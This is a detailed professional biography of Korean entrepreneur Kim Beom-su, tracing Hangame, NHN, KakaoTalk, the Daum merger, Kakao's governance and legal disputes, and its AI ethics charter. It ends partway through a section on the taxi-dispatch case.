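# Kim Beom-su: a professional biography of the founder of Hangame and Kakao

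## From Samsung SDS to Hangame and NHN

Kim Beom-su, also known as Brian Kim, is a South Korean entrepreneur born in 1966. In 1998 he founded Hangame, an online portal for card and board games. Hangame merged with the search portal Naver in 2000, and Kim helped lead the combined company, NHN. He later built Kakao, the internet group behind KakaoTalk, the mobile messenger that most South Koreans use. Yoon (2017), in *'Serial entrepreneurs' pioneer IT industry*, counted him among the few in the industry who had launched several thriving businesses. He was later prosecuted over Kakao's purchase of the music company SM Entertainment. Two courts acquitted him, and the acquittal became final on 27 November 2026, when prosecutors decided against a last appeal, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오 SM엔터 인수부터 김범수 무죄 확정까지 '격랑의 3년 9개월'*.

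| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Joins Samsung Data Systems, now Samsung SDS |
| 1998 | Opens an internet café, or PC bang; founds Hangame in November |
| 2000 | Merges Hangame with Naver |
| March 2003 | In post as co-chief executive of NHN, with Lee Hae-jin |
| 2005 or later | Chief executive of NHN USA |
| 2007 or 2008 | Leaves NHN |
| 2010 | Launches KakaoTalk |
| 2014 | Chairman of Daum Kakao, after the merger with the web portal Daum |
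| By 2020 | Has also taken the post of chief executive at Kakao Brain, an AI company he set up |
| March 2022 | Gives up the chairmanship of Kakao |
| November 2023 | Chairs Kakao's management reform committee |
| January 2024 | Co-chairs the CA Council, which coordinates Kakao's affiliates |
| March 2025 | Steps back on health grounds; stays head of the Future Initiative Center, Kakao's unit for long-term plans |
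| November 2026 | Still heads the Future Initiative Center |

The dates from 2023 onward come from 정 (2026), *3년 사법 족쇄 푼 카카오 김범수 '경영 복귀' 여부 주목*. Zonebourse's financial database entry, *Beom-Soo Kim*, lists the end of the chairmanship and the NHN USA post. Bu's profile, *No Limits to the Name Kakao" Adventurer Preparing for Season 2*, mentions the Kakao Brain post.

### Industrial engineering and Samsung

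Kim entered Seoul National University in 1986 to study industrial engineering, according to 비즈한국's *Kakao Founder Kim Beom-su Arrested*, a July 2024 profile. He earned a bachelor's and then a master's degree in the subject. He was introduced to computers when he visited a friend whose business sold bulletin board software, which let people with personal computers leave each other messages and chat over a telephone line. In a 2011 interview quoted by Han in *How KakaoTalk Founder Became SKorea's Rarest Billionaire*, Kim called the visit "my first experience of seeing a hyperlinked world". He spent three months learning how computers worked, resolved to find an employer that had them, and got a job as a result. Han presents the visit as the inspiration for KakaoTalk, which appeared some two decades later.

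Kim joined Samsung Data Systems, the Samsung group's computer services firm, in 1992 and stayed for six years, starting as a developer of online communication services. The firm ran Unitel, a "PC communication" service that customers dialled in to for message boards and chat rooms. Koreans used such services before the web became common.

He also met people there who would reappear throughout his career. Lee Hae-jin went on to found Naver, and Kim Jung-ho later headed NHN's global games business. Namgung Hoon, a junior colleague who had joined the firm because of Unitel, followed Kim Beom-su when he left and years later ran Kakao's games company.

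### A PC bang and the program that ran it

Kim left Samsung in 1998, in the wake of the Asian financial crisis. It was a bad time to sell software to Korean consumers. People who had paid a lot for a computer expected the programs to be free, and piracy was so common that developers of popular games could not recover their costs (전, 2026, *불법복제의 절망을 넘어*). Developers responded by moving to online games, which nobody could copy onto a disk.

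Few homes had the fast connection that such games needed, so players went to PC bangs, which rented out good computers and fast lines by the hour. The strategy game *StarCraft* kept PC bangs full. Kim opened one called Mission Number One in front of Hanyang University in Seoul. KoreaWho's *Kim Beom-soo* (2023) describes it as the largest in the country.

For a first-time founder, the café had an advantage over a game studio because customers paid on the day, while a studio spends for a year or more before it earns anything. Like every other café owner, Kim had to keep track of when each customer sat down, when they left and what they owed. According to 비즈한국, he created a program that managed the time and fees, used it in his own café and then sold it to other owners.

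Namgung, who had quit Samsung against his parents' wishes, travelled the country selling the program to PC bangs for Kim, according to Lee in *Namgung Hoon, CEO of Kakao Games, Fuels Leap to Global Gaming Company*. A café can only rent out the seats it has, but a finished program costs almost nothing to supply to another buyer. 비즈한국 traces Hangame's seed money to income from the program.

Selling the program also gave Kim's small team contacts at places where a new online game could find an audience, since each owner who bought it had a room full of connected computers and customers who had come to play. The trade magazine *Digital Contents* later credited PC bangs with the spread of *StarCraft* and the early Korean online games, and advised game companies to use them more for promotion than for sales. It is hard to say how many of Hangame's first players came from PC bangs that ran Kim's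 program, but he had these contacts before he had a game to promote.

Internet cafés (PC bangs) also took in more money than online games for years. In a Seoul National University case study of NHN, 김 put their 2002 revenue at 1.475 trillion won, still more than three times the 452 billion won for online games.

Accounts of the starting capital differ. 비즈한국 says it came from the management program, while KoreaWho says it came from the savings from the PC bang as a whole. A third account says Kim started with $184,000 from friends and family. These accounts need not conflict, since the third also says the company began as an internet café. The family money may have paid for the café, and the café and its program may then have paid for the game portal.

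### Ten million players who paid nothing

Hangame offered Go-Stop, a Korean game played with flower cards, along with poker and similar games. They were a sensible choice for a company with little money. In a comparison of game types by KOCCA (2010), the state agency for the content industry, a small web game took three to six months to develop, while a large online role-playing game took one to two years or more. A round of the small game lasted about three minutes, and a session of the role-playing game ran past two hours. The small games drew people from their teens to their forties, and most Koreans already knew the rules of Go-Stop.

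But a competitor could build the same thing just as cheaply, so the main protection was size. A card player wants a full table right away, and the portal with the most players can always offer one, which draws in more players. KOCCA noted that barriers to entry were low, yet a few leaders, including Hangame, had come to dominate.

KoreaWho reports that Hangame gained 10 million members within a year and a half, an average of roughly 18,000 a day. Daum, then the best-known Korean portal, took about three years to reach the same number, from the launch of its free email in May 1997 to 2000.

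Whether Hangame reached 10 million members before the merger depends on when the 18 months began. 비즈한국 dates Hangame's founding to November 1998. Counting from then, the 18 months end in May 2000, and Hangame would have reached 10 million on its own. But Lee says Namgung joined as a co-founder in 1999. If the count begins when the games went online, some time after the company's founding, part of the growth may have come after the merger, when Naver was sending visitors to Hangame. The total is plausible, since Digital Contents reported 17 million registered members for January 2004. But membership overstates use, because Hangame had about 5.5 million separate visitors a month in early 2004, about a third of its membership.

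A card game between strangers needs a server to deal the cards, keep each hand hidden and relay every move immediately. The company had to pay for enough machines and bandwidth to handle its busiest hour, which in January 2004 meant 210,000 people playing at the same time.

In 2000 Hangame had many players but none who paid, so growth alone could not help its finances. Let N be the number of players, c the monthly cost of serving each one, p the share who pay, and a the amount each paying player spends per month. Before fixed costs, the portal's monthly result is N × (pa − c). With nothing on sale, p is zero and the result is −Nc, so ten times as many players means ten times the loss. Once pa is larger than c, adding players improves the result.

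### The merger with Naver

Lee Hae-jin's company, Navercom, dated from June 1999 and ran the Naver search service, which had started in January 1998, but it had not managed to overtake its rivals in the portal market. 비즈한국 describes the 2000 deal as one between Hangame, which was struggling with the cost of its traffic, and a company struggling with its market position. Hangame could bring many regular visitors to a portal, which could give them more to do and share the cost of serving them.

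Naver had tried another partner first. In March 2000 it agreed in outline to merge through a stock swap with Serome Technology, whose main product, Dialpad, offered free phone calls over the internet. It would have been the largest merger yet between Korean internet firms. Then the Kosdaq, Korea's market for young companies, slumped. Serome's shares lost nearly three quarters of their peak value, and Serome called off the merger in April, according to Internet News' *Serome Technology, Naver.com Merger Fails* (2000). This was probably lucky for Naver, because the merger would have tied it to a second free service that cost money to run.

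Kim's alternatives were not attractive either. He could look for investors in a falling market, or he could charge the PC bangs, which would have meant billing the owners who put Hangame's games in front of customers. The game company CCR announced in early 2001 that it would charge PC bangs for its game *Fortress 2*, and KOCCA dates the paid market for casual games from that step. Kim could also charge players a monthly fee, but he risked losing them to free card games elsewhere. A merger gave him time to find a better option. Other Korean internet firms were also short of profit and trying to combine, as Hyundai Research Institute (2000) observed in August 2000.

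비즈한국, KoreaWho and Han describe the merger without giving the ratio at which owners of one company received shares in the other, so they do not show how Kim and Lee valued the two businesses. The sources also differ slightly on the date. Han puts the merger in 2000, while Lee's profile of Namgung has him moving to NHN two years after 1999. NHN Japan (2003), the group's Japanese subsidiary, said that NHN stood for "Next Human Network".

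To address its revenue problem, the company kept its games free and sold extras. Digital Contents reported in early 2004 that anyone could play, and that players could pay a flat fee for a premium service with extra conveniences or buy individual items. In Japan the company also sold avatars, the figures that represent players on screen. Once designed, such items cost almost nothing to supply, and players who never buy them still give paying players people to play with. KoreaWho credits the combination of free games on Naver and paid in-game items with a large rise in revenue.

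Figures from the time show that the company could earn as much as a successful subscription game while nearly everyone played for free. NHN's games brought in about 20.4 billion won in the third quarter of 2003, or some 2,700 won a month for each of Hangame's 2.5 million daily users. An ordinary online game cost 20,000 to 30,000 won a month to play. About 270,000 subscribers paying 25,000 won a month would have produced the same revenue, and that number is equal to 1.6 per cent of Hangame's members.

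NHN's total revenue roughly doubled in 2003, three years after the merger. Hangame, Kim's side of the company, brought in 76.7 billion won that year, almost twice the 41.8 billion won from search.

Card games made money for Hangame, but critics accused it of turning gambling into a pastime. 비즈한국 lists "cyber money", a currency for use inside the games, among the measures Kim used to get through the controversy. The complaints continued for years.

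### Kim at NHN, and why he left

Kim and Lee were co-chief executives in March 2003, according to Money Today's *NHN Hangame Japan ranks as the second biggest game portal in Japan* (2003). Titles vary in later sources. Zonebourse lists Kim as a founder of Naver Corporation, which makes sense only because today's Naver descends from NHN; Lee founded the original Naver.

Hangame expanded abroad almost at once, opening Hangame Japan in December 2000. The Japanese portal had 1.85 million members by March 2003, having gained about 2,200 a day. That was an eighth of the rate reported for Hangame's early growth in Korea, although Japan had well over twice the population. About 11,000 of the Japanese members, or 0.6 per cent, were online at the same time, compared with 1.2 per cent in Korea the following January. Hangame Japan still ranked second among Japanese game portals.

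NHN next expanded to the United States with NHN USA, founded in 2005. It offered card, puzzle, board, shooter and role-playing games, and Kim served as its chief executive. Namgung was its chief operating officer and then its head before leaving in September 2008, so Kim must have handed over the post before then.

This fits Han's account that Kim left the company in 2007 slightly better than 비즈한국's date of 2008. The evidence is not conclusive, because he could have given up the American post but kept another.

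The accounts agree more on the cause. Han writes that Kim and his partner differed over the direction of the business, and KoreaWho mentions a disagreement with Lee Hae-jin. According to 비즈한국, the two men's interests diverged because Hangame kept drawing complaints about gambling, while Naver became able to support itself through services such as Knowledge iN, where users answer one another's questions. On that reading, the merger had worked so well for Naver that it no longer needed the games. Naver must have reached that point fairly late, because in 2003 search still earned little more than half as much as Hangame.

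Han quotes Kim as saying that the things he valued "were lost even as I was gaining financial wealth" and that he wanted to find them again. Kim was describing the break he took after leaving NHN, so this may explain his time away better than his departure. By Han's count, he went about two years without work, ending in 2009. But the company that grew into Kakao dates from 2006, so Kim already had his next business when he left NHN.

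## Founding Kakao, launching KakaoTalk and merging with Daum

When Kim left NHN, he already had another business, IWILAB, founded in December 2006. According to Forbes' *How KakaoTalk's Billionaire Creator Ignited A Global Messaging War* (2015), he put his own money into it while still working for NHN in the United States, and ran it as an incubator for Korean entrepreneurs in Mountain View, California. He looked for someone else to be chief executive. In Kakao's account of its early years, a professor of industrial engineering at Seoul National University put him in touch with Lee Je-beom, who had founded a small start-up in his late twenties. The two men got on over drinks and set up the firm together. A chief technology officer known as Young joined in May 2007. Staff used English names to avoid the Korean custom of addressing colleagues by rank, and Kim went by Brian.

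### Web services that few people used

IWILAB's first product was buru.com, a bookmarking website for the American market. It then launched wisia.com, where users posted and rated information, on the theory that combining many people's ratings would produce good advice. At the end of 2008 the firm gave up its American corporation and added a third service, agit.

Each service drew about 30,000 to 40,000 users, while Hangame had attracted millions. The low numbers especially hurt wisia.com, because a site built on users' ratings has little to offer until many people have contributed. Young recalled that the firm had no successful product after more than three years. Its managers had expected a turning point in the fifth year and planned to close the company if that failed. Planners and developers argued bitterly, and an engineer called Scott thought he would soon have to leave. Most of the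 money was Kim's, which probably helps explain why the firm lasted that long without a success.

### Three apps and one that took off

Kim had been impressed by the iPhone since its American launch in 2007. He brought IWILAB's staff back to Korea and joined them full-time. The phone did not go on sale in Korea until November 2009, and before then the developers worked with iPhones and iPod Touches they had brought from the United States.

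Kim decided to move from websites to mobile apps. Lee Je-beom explained the choice of messaging in an interview with Ryu Joo (2011), in *For a Better World, KaKao Talk*. Lee expected communication to be the largest market on the mobile internet, as search had been on desktop computers.

The firm then built several apps at once. Forbes lists a Twitter-like service, a group-messaging product and an app for free one-to-one chat. Kim later said he had only 20 people in Korea while competing with much larger companies, so each app can have had only a handful of developers. Spreading so few people over three products was a risk, but the firm had already guessed wrong several times about what users wanted, and small apps let it find out with little investment.

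The two-person chat app became KakaoTalk, which IWILAB released in March 2010. According to Kakao, the firm hoped for 100,000 users and had them in five days. Bu reports that once downloads passed 100,000, the company stopped work on all its other apps to concentrate on KakaoTalk.

An early investor told Forbes that Kim knew "from day one" that messaging could carry games, shopping and payments. But Park Young-tae, an editor at the Korea Economic Daily who interviewed Kim at the time, said in a recollection published by Kakao that Kim described KakaoTalk as a supplementary product meant to help other services grow. Park's account fits better with the fact that the firm was building three apps. Kim's good judgement lay more in quickly dropping the other two than in foreseeing what messaging could become.

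### Why a free messenger spread

When KakaoTalk launched, WhatsApp had offered messages over a phone's data connection since June 2009 and already had Korean users. But KakaoTalk was free, while WhatsApp cost 99 cents a year. An ordinary text message in Korea cost 30 won, so someone without a bundled allowance who sent 20 a day would pay 18,000 won a month. Kim told Forbes that KakaoTalk would have struggled if the phone companies had made texts free.

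KakaoTalk identified people by their phone numbers. When someone installed it, phone contacts who also had the app appeared automatically, so users did not need to create a user name or send invitations. Friends who later bought a smartphone and installed the app appeared too, and messaging them was free. Kakao says that two rival messengers from large Korean companies required an account with a particular portal.

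Group chat also helped. Kakao calls KakaoTalk the first mobile messenger to offer it, and Forbes names the feature as a reason Koreans preferred KakaoTalk to WhatsApp. Group chat puts pressure on people to join, since anyone without the app misses what their friends are saying.

| Date | KakaoTalk users |
|---|---|
| March 2010 | 100,000, five days after launch |
| September 2010 | 1 million |
| December 2010 | 5 million |
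| April 2011 | 10 million |
| September 2011 | 20 million |
| March 2012 | 42 million |
| June 2012 | 50 million |
| November 2013 | 110 million |
| May 2014 | 140 million |

The June 2012 figure comes from Kakao. The November 2013 figure comes from Citizen Lab's *Asia Chats* (2013), which reported that over 40 per cent of users were outside South Korea. The last figure comes from Taipei Times (2014), which counted about 35 million users in South Korea, more than 90 per cent of the country's smartphone owners. The totals overstate how many people used the app, particularly abroad. In early 2015 Forbes reported that three quarters of South Korea's 50 million people used it each month, as did 10.8 million people elsewhere. That is about 48 million monthly users, less than a third of the 158 million registered users in Han's profile.

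Growth sped up after August 2010, when the company released an Android version. A developer called Brandon had built it in time for Samsung's Galaxy S. Daily sign-ups began to exceed 100,000, more than any earlier IWILAB service had attracted in total.

The developers had written a very simple server program and fixed its faults as they appeared. Kim ordered more servers every week, but they took three weeks to arrive from China, so the company switched off extras such as uploading profile pictures to keep messages moving. On 17 December 2010, the day of the first heavy snowfall since the launch, 3 million users sent photographs of the snow at once and the servers failed for two hours. In 2011 the company rebuilt its systems for speed, partly in response to a new rival that reached 10 million downloads in five months.

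### Paying for it

IWILAB took the name Kakao in October 2010, when its app KakaoTalk was popular but the company had almost no income. Reporters kept asking whether it would charge users, and the company repeatedly promised not to. A fee would have brought in money at once, but it would also have removed the app's advantage over WhatsApp and text messages. Kim Hyun-ah, an editor at the news site eDaily who covered the company, recalled Kim Beom-su's reasoning that if millions of people made the app a habit, someone would invest and others would bring ideas for making money.

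Several Korean investors turned Kim down. He put in his own money and ended up with 80 per cent of the company, according to Forbes. Friends also invested. By April 2012 Kakao had raised $24 million from outside investors and was looking for more. 비즈한국 puts Kakao's 2012 funding at 92 billion won, with 72 billion from Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns the messenger WeChat, and 20 billion from the Korean game company Wemade.

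Tencent held 13.3 per cent of Kakao two years later. If Tencent's 72 billion won bought a stake of about that size, the deal valued Kakao at roughly 540 billion won.

Kakao's first source of income was a gift shop inside the messenger, opened at the end of 2010, where users bought presents and sent them to friends in a chat. The shop did well, but its income could not keep up with the cost of serving nearly 20 million people, according to Kakao's *Games have become part of everyday life*. In November 2011 the company added animated stickers, which it calls emoticons. Some of the artists also created online comics, and Kakao had to work out how to share the proceeds with them.

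Games made the company profitable. From July 2012 Kakao offered games that people played through their KakaoTalk accounts. Early successes included the puzzle game *Anipang*. Game makers could reach players who already had their friends listed in the app, and Kakao could earn money without charging for messages. This was close to Hangame's model of free games with paid extras. Kakao made its first profit in 2012, 7 billion won according to 비즈한국. In 2013 it had an operating profit of 65.9 billion won on revenue of 210.8 billion. Games supplied 64 per cent of KakaoTalk's revenue by 2014, according to Han.

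### Losing Japan

Kakao did less well abroad. It was gaining its first users in Japan when the March 2011 earthquake struck, and many people turned to KakaoTalk because phone and text networks were overloaded. Naver, led by Kim's former partner Lee Hae-jin, launched a competing messenger, Line, there in June. Naver spent heavily on television advertising, and Line had 60 million downloads by September 2012.

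Kim told Forbes that Kakao needed another six months to a year to secure its lead. He said its small staff in Korea was already competing with Samsung and Line, and sending even two people abroad would have hurt. Sirgoo Lee, who became Kakao's co-chief executive, blamed the product. Japanese users already had free email on their phones, so free texting did not appeal to them, while Line advertised free calls, which Kakao had yet to launch. The two explanations are compatible, since more staff might have let Kakao launch free calls sooner.

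Kim met Pony Ma, the founder of Kakao's investor Tencent, in Shenzhen in June 2012 and found him sceptical that messaging could be a full business. Kakao's game revenue then showed that it could, and Kim complained that Tencent copied the Korean games for its own market. By early 2015 Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, had 468 million monthly users.

### The merger with Daum

In May 2014 Kakao agreed to merge with Daum, a web portal founded in 1995 and listed on Kosdaq. Kakao had been planning its own share offering for 2015. Unlike the merger, which was paid for in shares, an offering would have raised cash from new investors, and Kakao would not have had to manage an older business.

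Sirgoo Lee argued for the merger by saying that it "took too long" for Kakao to grow on its own while overseas competitors were expanding quickly. Daum brought a search engine, news, email, a large advertising business and 2,600 employees, compared with Kakao's 600. It was also publicly listed, so Kakao's owners could get tradable shares within months without finding buyers for a new issue. Daum needed help too, because it handled about a fifth of Korean searches, compared with Naver's three quarters, and its messenger, My People, had lost to KakaoTalk.

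Daum legally absorbed Kakao, issuing new shares to Kakao's shareholders in exchange for their old ones. Global Venturing's *Kakao and Daum close $9.4bn merger* calls this a reverse merger because Kakao was worth almost four times as much as Daum. Today's Kakao is therefore legally the company founded as Daum in 1995. It became Daum Kakao in 2014 and Kakao in 2015.

Kakao (2014) gave the exchange ratio as 1.5557456 new Daum shares for each Kakao share. The ratio does not reveal who would control the merged company, since that also depends on how many shares each side had. Let K be the number of Kakao shares and D the number of Daum shares. After the exchange, Kakao's former owners together hold this fraction of the merged company:

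s = 1.5557K / (1.5557K + D)

Taipei Times reported that Kim held 30 per cent of Kakao and would hold 22.23 per cent of the merged company, Daum Kakao, or about 0.74 times his earlier percentage. The merger reduced the percentage stakes of Kakao's other shareholders in the same proportion.

| Shareholder | Share of Kakao before | Share of Daum Kakao after |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Beom-su | 30% | 22.2% |
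| K Cube Holdings, Kim's private holding company | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| Tencent | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| Other Kakao shareholders | 33% | about 24% |
| Daum's former shareholders | none | about 26% |

Kim was the merged company's largest shareholder because he had held the largest stake in Kakao, the larger of the two companies. Together with K Cube Holdings, he controlled 39.8 per cent, four times Tencent's share. Taipei Times reversed the share-exchange ratio, giving it as one Daum share for 1.55 Kakao shares. That ratio would have given Kim a personal stake of about 16 per cent, not the 22.23 per cent reported in the same article.

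The merger terms were generous to Kakao's shareholders. Daum had earned 72 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue in 2013 and 55 per cent of their operating profit, yet its shareholders kept only about 26 per cent of the new company. Bu gives Daum's value in the merger as 1.059 trillion won, which implies about 3 trillion for Kakao. Private trades in Kakao's shares had valued it at 2 trillion. Daum's shareholders accepted a smaller stake in exchange for Kakao's growth, and they gained at first, as Daum's market value had roughly doubled by the time the merger closed.

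The merger reduced the stake held by Kim and K Cube Holdings from 53.7 per cent of Kakao, an outright majority, to 39.8 per cent of the combined company. If Kakao had instead held an offering in which new shares made up a fifth of the enlarged company, they would have kept about 43 per cent, only modestly more. Their stake after the merger was still large enough to make it very hard for anyone to outvote Kim.

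Shareholders of both companies approved the merger on 27 August, according to The Egg's *Daum Kakao merger confirmed*, and it took effect on 1 October. Sirgoo Lee and Daum's chief executive, Choi Sae-hoon, ran the merged company together, as Daum Kakao (2014) announced. Kim stayed out of daily management and was to suggest the company's direction.

Combined revenue for the third quarter of 2014 was 221.8 billion won, with 64 per cent from advertising and 30 per cent from games. Kakao's owners now had a business that relied much less on games. Operating profit fell 6 per cent from a year earlier to 30.8 billion won, but Daum Kakao attributed 20.3 billion won of expenses to bonuses, share awards and fees for the merger. Without those expenses, profit would have risen by more than half.

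In 2022, years after the merger, the tax authorities examined a claim that Kim and K Cube Holdings had used it to evade about 800 billion won in tax. *National Tax Service Concludes "Proper Payment"* reports that the authorities found both had paid properly.

### Police access to messages

The new company faced a crisis over privacy from its first day. In September 2014 President Park Geun-hye complained about online insults against her, and prosecutors announced a team to pursue false rumours on the internet. KakaoTalk users began to worry about their private chats. On 1 October Jung Jin-woo, deputy leader of the small Labor Party, said police had used a warrant to obtain his KakaoTalk messages, and that this had exposed some 3,000 people who shared chat rooms with him. Many Koreans installed Telegram, a foreign messenger that advertised its encryption.

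The company first defended its compliance with the law and then apologised. On 13 October Sirgoo Lee announced that the company would no longer carry out wiretap warrants, and offered to take any punishment himself. Korean law distinguishes wiretap warrants from search warrants, which cover stored messages. Kakao had no equipment for intercepting messages as users sent them, so it had been answering wiretap warrants by handing over stored messages every few days.

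The company continued to obey search warrants but cut the time it kept messages to two or three days, so police would often find little left once they had a warrant. It also promised an encrypted chat mode. These technical changes protected users more firmly than its refusal to comply with wiretap warrants, because it began complying again in October 2015, this time hiding the identities of other people in a group chat. A year later the Supreme Court ruled that stored messages collected under a wiretap warrant were not valid evidence, and Kakao again stopped complying with such warrants.

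### What became of Daum

Kakao kept the stock market listing it gained in 2014 but eventually parted with the Daum portal. In 2025 it moved Daum into a separate subsidiary, AXZ. On 29 January 2026 the boards of Kakao and Upstage, a Korean AI start-up, approved a preliminary agreement for Upstage to take over AXZ, according to The Korea Times (2026). Upstage wanted Daum's search engine and decades of posts from its blogs and online communities, which it could use to train its language model, Solar.

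Upstage completed the purchase on 7 May, according to Asia Economy's *Upstage Completes Acquisition of Daum Operator AXZ*. Kakao again took shares as payment, but this time received only a minority stake in the buyer. Digital Today cites industry estimates of 15 to 25 per cent. In June Upstage put AXZ into a new group, Upstage Company, with Timely, which makes a platform for AI agents (Lee, 2026, *Upstage launches AI agent strategy with new ecosystem push*). In July Upstage, AXZ and the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI announced plans to combine Korean chips and a Korean language model in a commercial service (유, 2026, *업스테이지·다음·퓨리오사AI 뭉쳤다···국산 '풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화*).

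## Running Kakao as founder and chairman

After the Daum merger, Kim steered Kakao through the board, a series of committees and his shares, mostly without being its chief executive.

| Office | Dates | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the board | 2014 to March 2022 | Led the directors who oversee the chief executive |
| Chairman of the ESG committee | From January 2021 | Oversaw environmental, social and governance policy |
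| Head of the Future Initiative Center | 2022 to the present | Long-term plans |
| Chairman of the management reform committee | From November 2023 | Led reform during the SM investigation |
| Co-chairman of the CA Council | January 2024 to March 2025 | Coordinated the affiliates |

According to Buaeri's *Kakao Preparing for Season 2... Chairman Kim Beom-su to Lead ESG Committee*, the ESG committee's two other members were outside directors. On the day the board created the committee, Kakao adopted a governance charter that promised supervision by an independent board (Kakao, 2021). But Kim chaired both the committee and the board and was Kakao's largest shareholder, so the committee could hardly act as a check on him.

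### Control through K Cube Holdings

At the end of September 2022 Kim held 13.27 per cent of Kakao directly and K Cube Holdings held 10.51 per cent, according to Lee's *Fair Trade Commission Files Criminal Complaint Against Kakao's Kim Beom-su's Private Company*. Kim owns all of K Cube, so he controlled 23.78 per cent of the shares. This was down from 39.8 per cent after the Daum merger, but the remaining shares were widely held.

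The Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition regulator, tried to stop K Cube from voting its shares. Korean law generally bars financial companies in large business groups from voting their shares in domestic affiliates. K Cube had registered as a software and leasing business, but more than 95 per cent of its revenue in 2020 and 2021 came from dividends and investments. So in December 2022 the commission classed it as a financial company, ordered it to stop voting and reported it to prosecutors. The commission did not accuse Kim, because it had no proof that he had directed the votes.

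In 2020 Kakao's management proposed cutting the notice for board meetings from seven days to three. The National Pension Service and some small shareholders objected that this would make it harder for outside directors to attend. The commission concluded that the proposal would probably have failed without K Cube's votes.

K Cube replied that it had bought the shares with its own money and managed its assets like any ordinary company. The Seoul High Court agreed in December 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Orders Cancellation of Correction Order Against Kakao Kim Beom-su's Private Company*. The commission had looked at the source of K Cube's income, but the judges asked whose money it was investing. They read the law as a way to stop business groups from expanding with customers' deposits, and K Cube had no depositors. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling, and prosecutors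 dropped the charge in May 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Clear Kim Beom-su's Company K Cube of 'Geumsan Separation Violation'*.

An earlier case was against Kim personally. When Kakao first came under the rules for large business groups in 2016, he had to submit a list of its affiliates, and the list omitted five. Kim contested a summary fine of 100 million won and was acquitted at all three levels of court, finally by the Supreme Court in February 2020. The list was incomplete, but the prosecution had not proved that he meant to file a false one.

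### Growth through affiliates and the 2021 backlash

Kakao had 45 affiliates in 2016 and 118 by mid-2021. It preferred to set up or buy a separate company for each line of business, such as banking, payments, taxis or online comics. Each company could bring in its own investors, reward its managers with its own shares and eventually list on the stock market. This let Kakao expand faster than it could have with its own money, and KakaoTalk gave every new service a ready audience.

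The same approach brought Kakao into competition with small businesses. The group had interests in hair salon bookings, flower delivery and indoor golf, and critics accused it of using the messenger to take over neighbourhood trades. In August 2021 Kakao Mobility, the taxi affiliate, raised the top fee for priority hailing to 5,000 won, then reversed the increase after protests. Within weeks, politicians and regulators were criticising the company.

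In 2020 Kim told staff that Kakao's next decade should include a role in "solving social issues", Buaeri reported. In September 2021 Kakao promised to leave businesses that competed with small traders, spend 300 billion won over five years to support its partners, and turn K Cube into a company with a social purpose. Kim appeared before three National Assembly committees that October, apologised and repeated the main commitments.

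Kakao kept some of these promises quickly. Kakao Mobility dropped the priority fee and its flower and snack deliveries. Shrinking the group took much longer. In April 2022 the company said it would shed 30 to 40 of its 138 affiliates by the end of the year, but it had 147 in May 2023, partly because SM Entertainment had joined the group with its own subsidiaries. The number did not fall below 100 until 2025. In June 2026 Kakao gave up its place as the largest shareholder of Kakao Games. According to ZDNet Korea, the buyer, with 33.43 per cent, was LY Corporation of Japan, which runs KakaoTalk's old rival Line.

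Running the businesses as separate companies also gave their managers incentives that Kim could not easily control from the parent's board. In December 2021, weeks after the payments affiliate Kakao Pay went public, its chief executive and seven other managers sold about 90 billion won of its shares. The chief executive had been due to take over at Kakao but withdrew in January 2022. Namgung Hoon, a colleague of Kim's since their time at Samsung, took the job instead.

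### The 2022 outage

On 15 October 2022 a fire at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, shut down KakaoTalk and many of the group's other services. Kakao had not kept enough working copies of its systems elsewhere, and full recovery took more than five days. Namgung resigned after seven months in the job, and Kim answered lawmakers' questions on 24 October.

Kakao was already building its own data centre, due for completion in 2023, so it had seen the need for more capacity, but its failure was relying so heavily on one site until then. In *Kakao's Kim Beom-su Faces Worst Year Yet*, Choi listed the outage with the Kakao Pay affair and the K Cube case among the year's blows to Kim. Kim had given up the chairmanship in March, but the public still held him responsible.

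### Brian Impact and the giving pledge

In February 2021, before the backlash, Kim promised to give away more than half of his wealth. He put the promise in writing in March by joining the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started as a public commitment for the very rich. He then set up the foundation Brian Impact, which funds non-profits and social enterprises, particularly those that apply technology to social problems.

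Korean newspapers put Kim's wealth at more than 10 trillion won at the time, so the promise was worth over 5 trillion. It is worth far less now. In November 2026 Kakao set aside 150 billion won to buy about 1.16 per cent of its own shares, which values the company at roughly 12.9 trillion won. At that valuation, a stake of 23.78 per cent would be worth about 3.1 trillion won, and half of that about 1.5 trillion. Kim may have other assets, but most of the fall comes from Kakao's share price and does not mean he broke his promise.

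How much he has given so far is unclear. The Giving Pledge is not legally binding, and signatories can meet it in their lifetimes or through their wills, so he has no deadline. Money Kakao spends on its partners is separate from the pledge because it belongs to all the company's shareholders.

### Kakao Brain and the algorithm ethics charter

Kim took a direct part in the group's early work on AI. Kakao founded Kakao Brain in 2017 with 20 billion won, and he served as its first chief executive, although he left that job to others at Kakao itself. Kakao Brain later built a Korean language model, KoGPT, and an image generator, Karlo. Kakao took over that business in 2024.

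In January 2018, while Kim chaired the board, Kakao published its algorithm ethics charter, which the company describes as the first from a Korean firm. The version in Kakao's *AI Ethics* has eight principles. The five oldest cover benefit to humanity, bias, training data, protection from manipulation, and explanations to users. Kakao added principles on social inclusion in 2019, children in 2020 and privacy in 2022 (Kakao, 2024).

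The company followed the charter with a technology ethics committee, set up in July 2022 to check services across the group and assess their risks. Its members included the technology chiefs of Kakao Mobility and Kakao Brain (Kakao, 2022). They knew how the systems worked, but they were also reviewing products that they or their close colleagues had built.

In March 2023 the committee turned the charter into guidelines for the whole group. A clause on "user agency", written with the Korean Society of AI Ethics, followed in 2024. It warns against excessive dependence on AI. Kakao did not bring in outsiders regularly until 2026, when an advisory panel of seven experts in AI safety, law, philosophy and children's rights held its first regular meeting on 29 July (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*). Kakao promised to reflect the panel's advice in its policies and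 to publish its activities, but the panel cannot block a product.

These company documents quote executives and academics but include no statement by Kim about the charter. His chairmanship makes it likely that he approved of it, but not that he wrote it or had strong views on its contents.

### Testing the charter against the taxi-dispatch case

The charter commits Kakao to "ensure that algorithms shall not generate biased results". Kakao Mobility's taxi app is a good test of that promise, because its algorithm decides which drivers get work. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, put the app's share of the taxi-hailing market at more than 90 per cent. Kakao Mobility also had about 74 per cent of the market for franchised taxis, whose drivers pay to belong to a brand such as the company's own Kakao T Blue.

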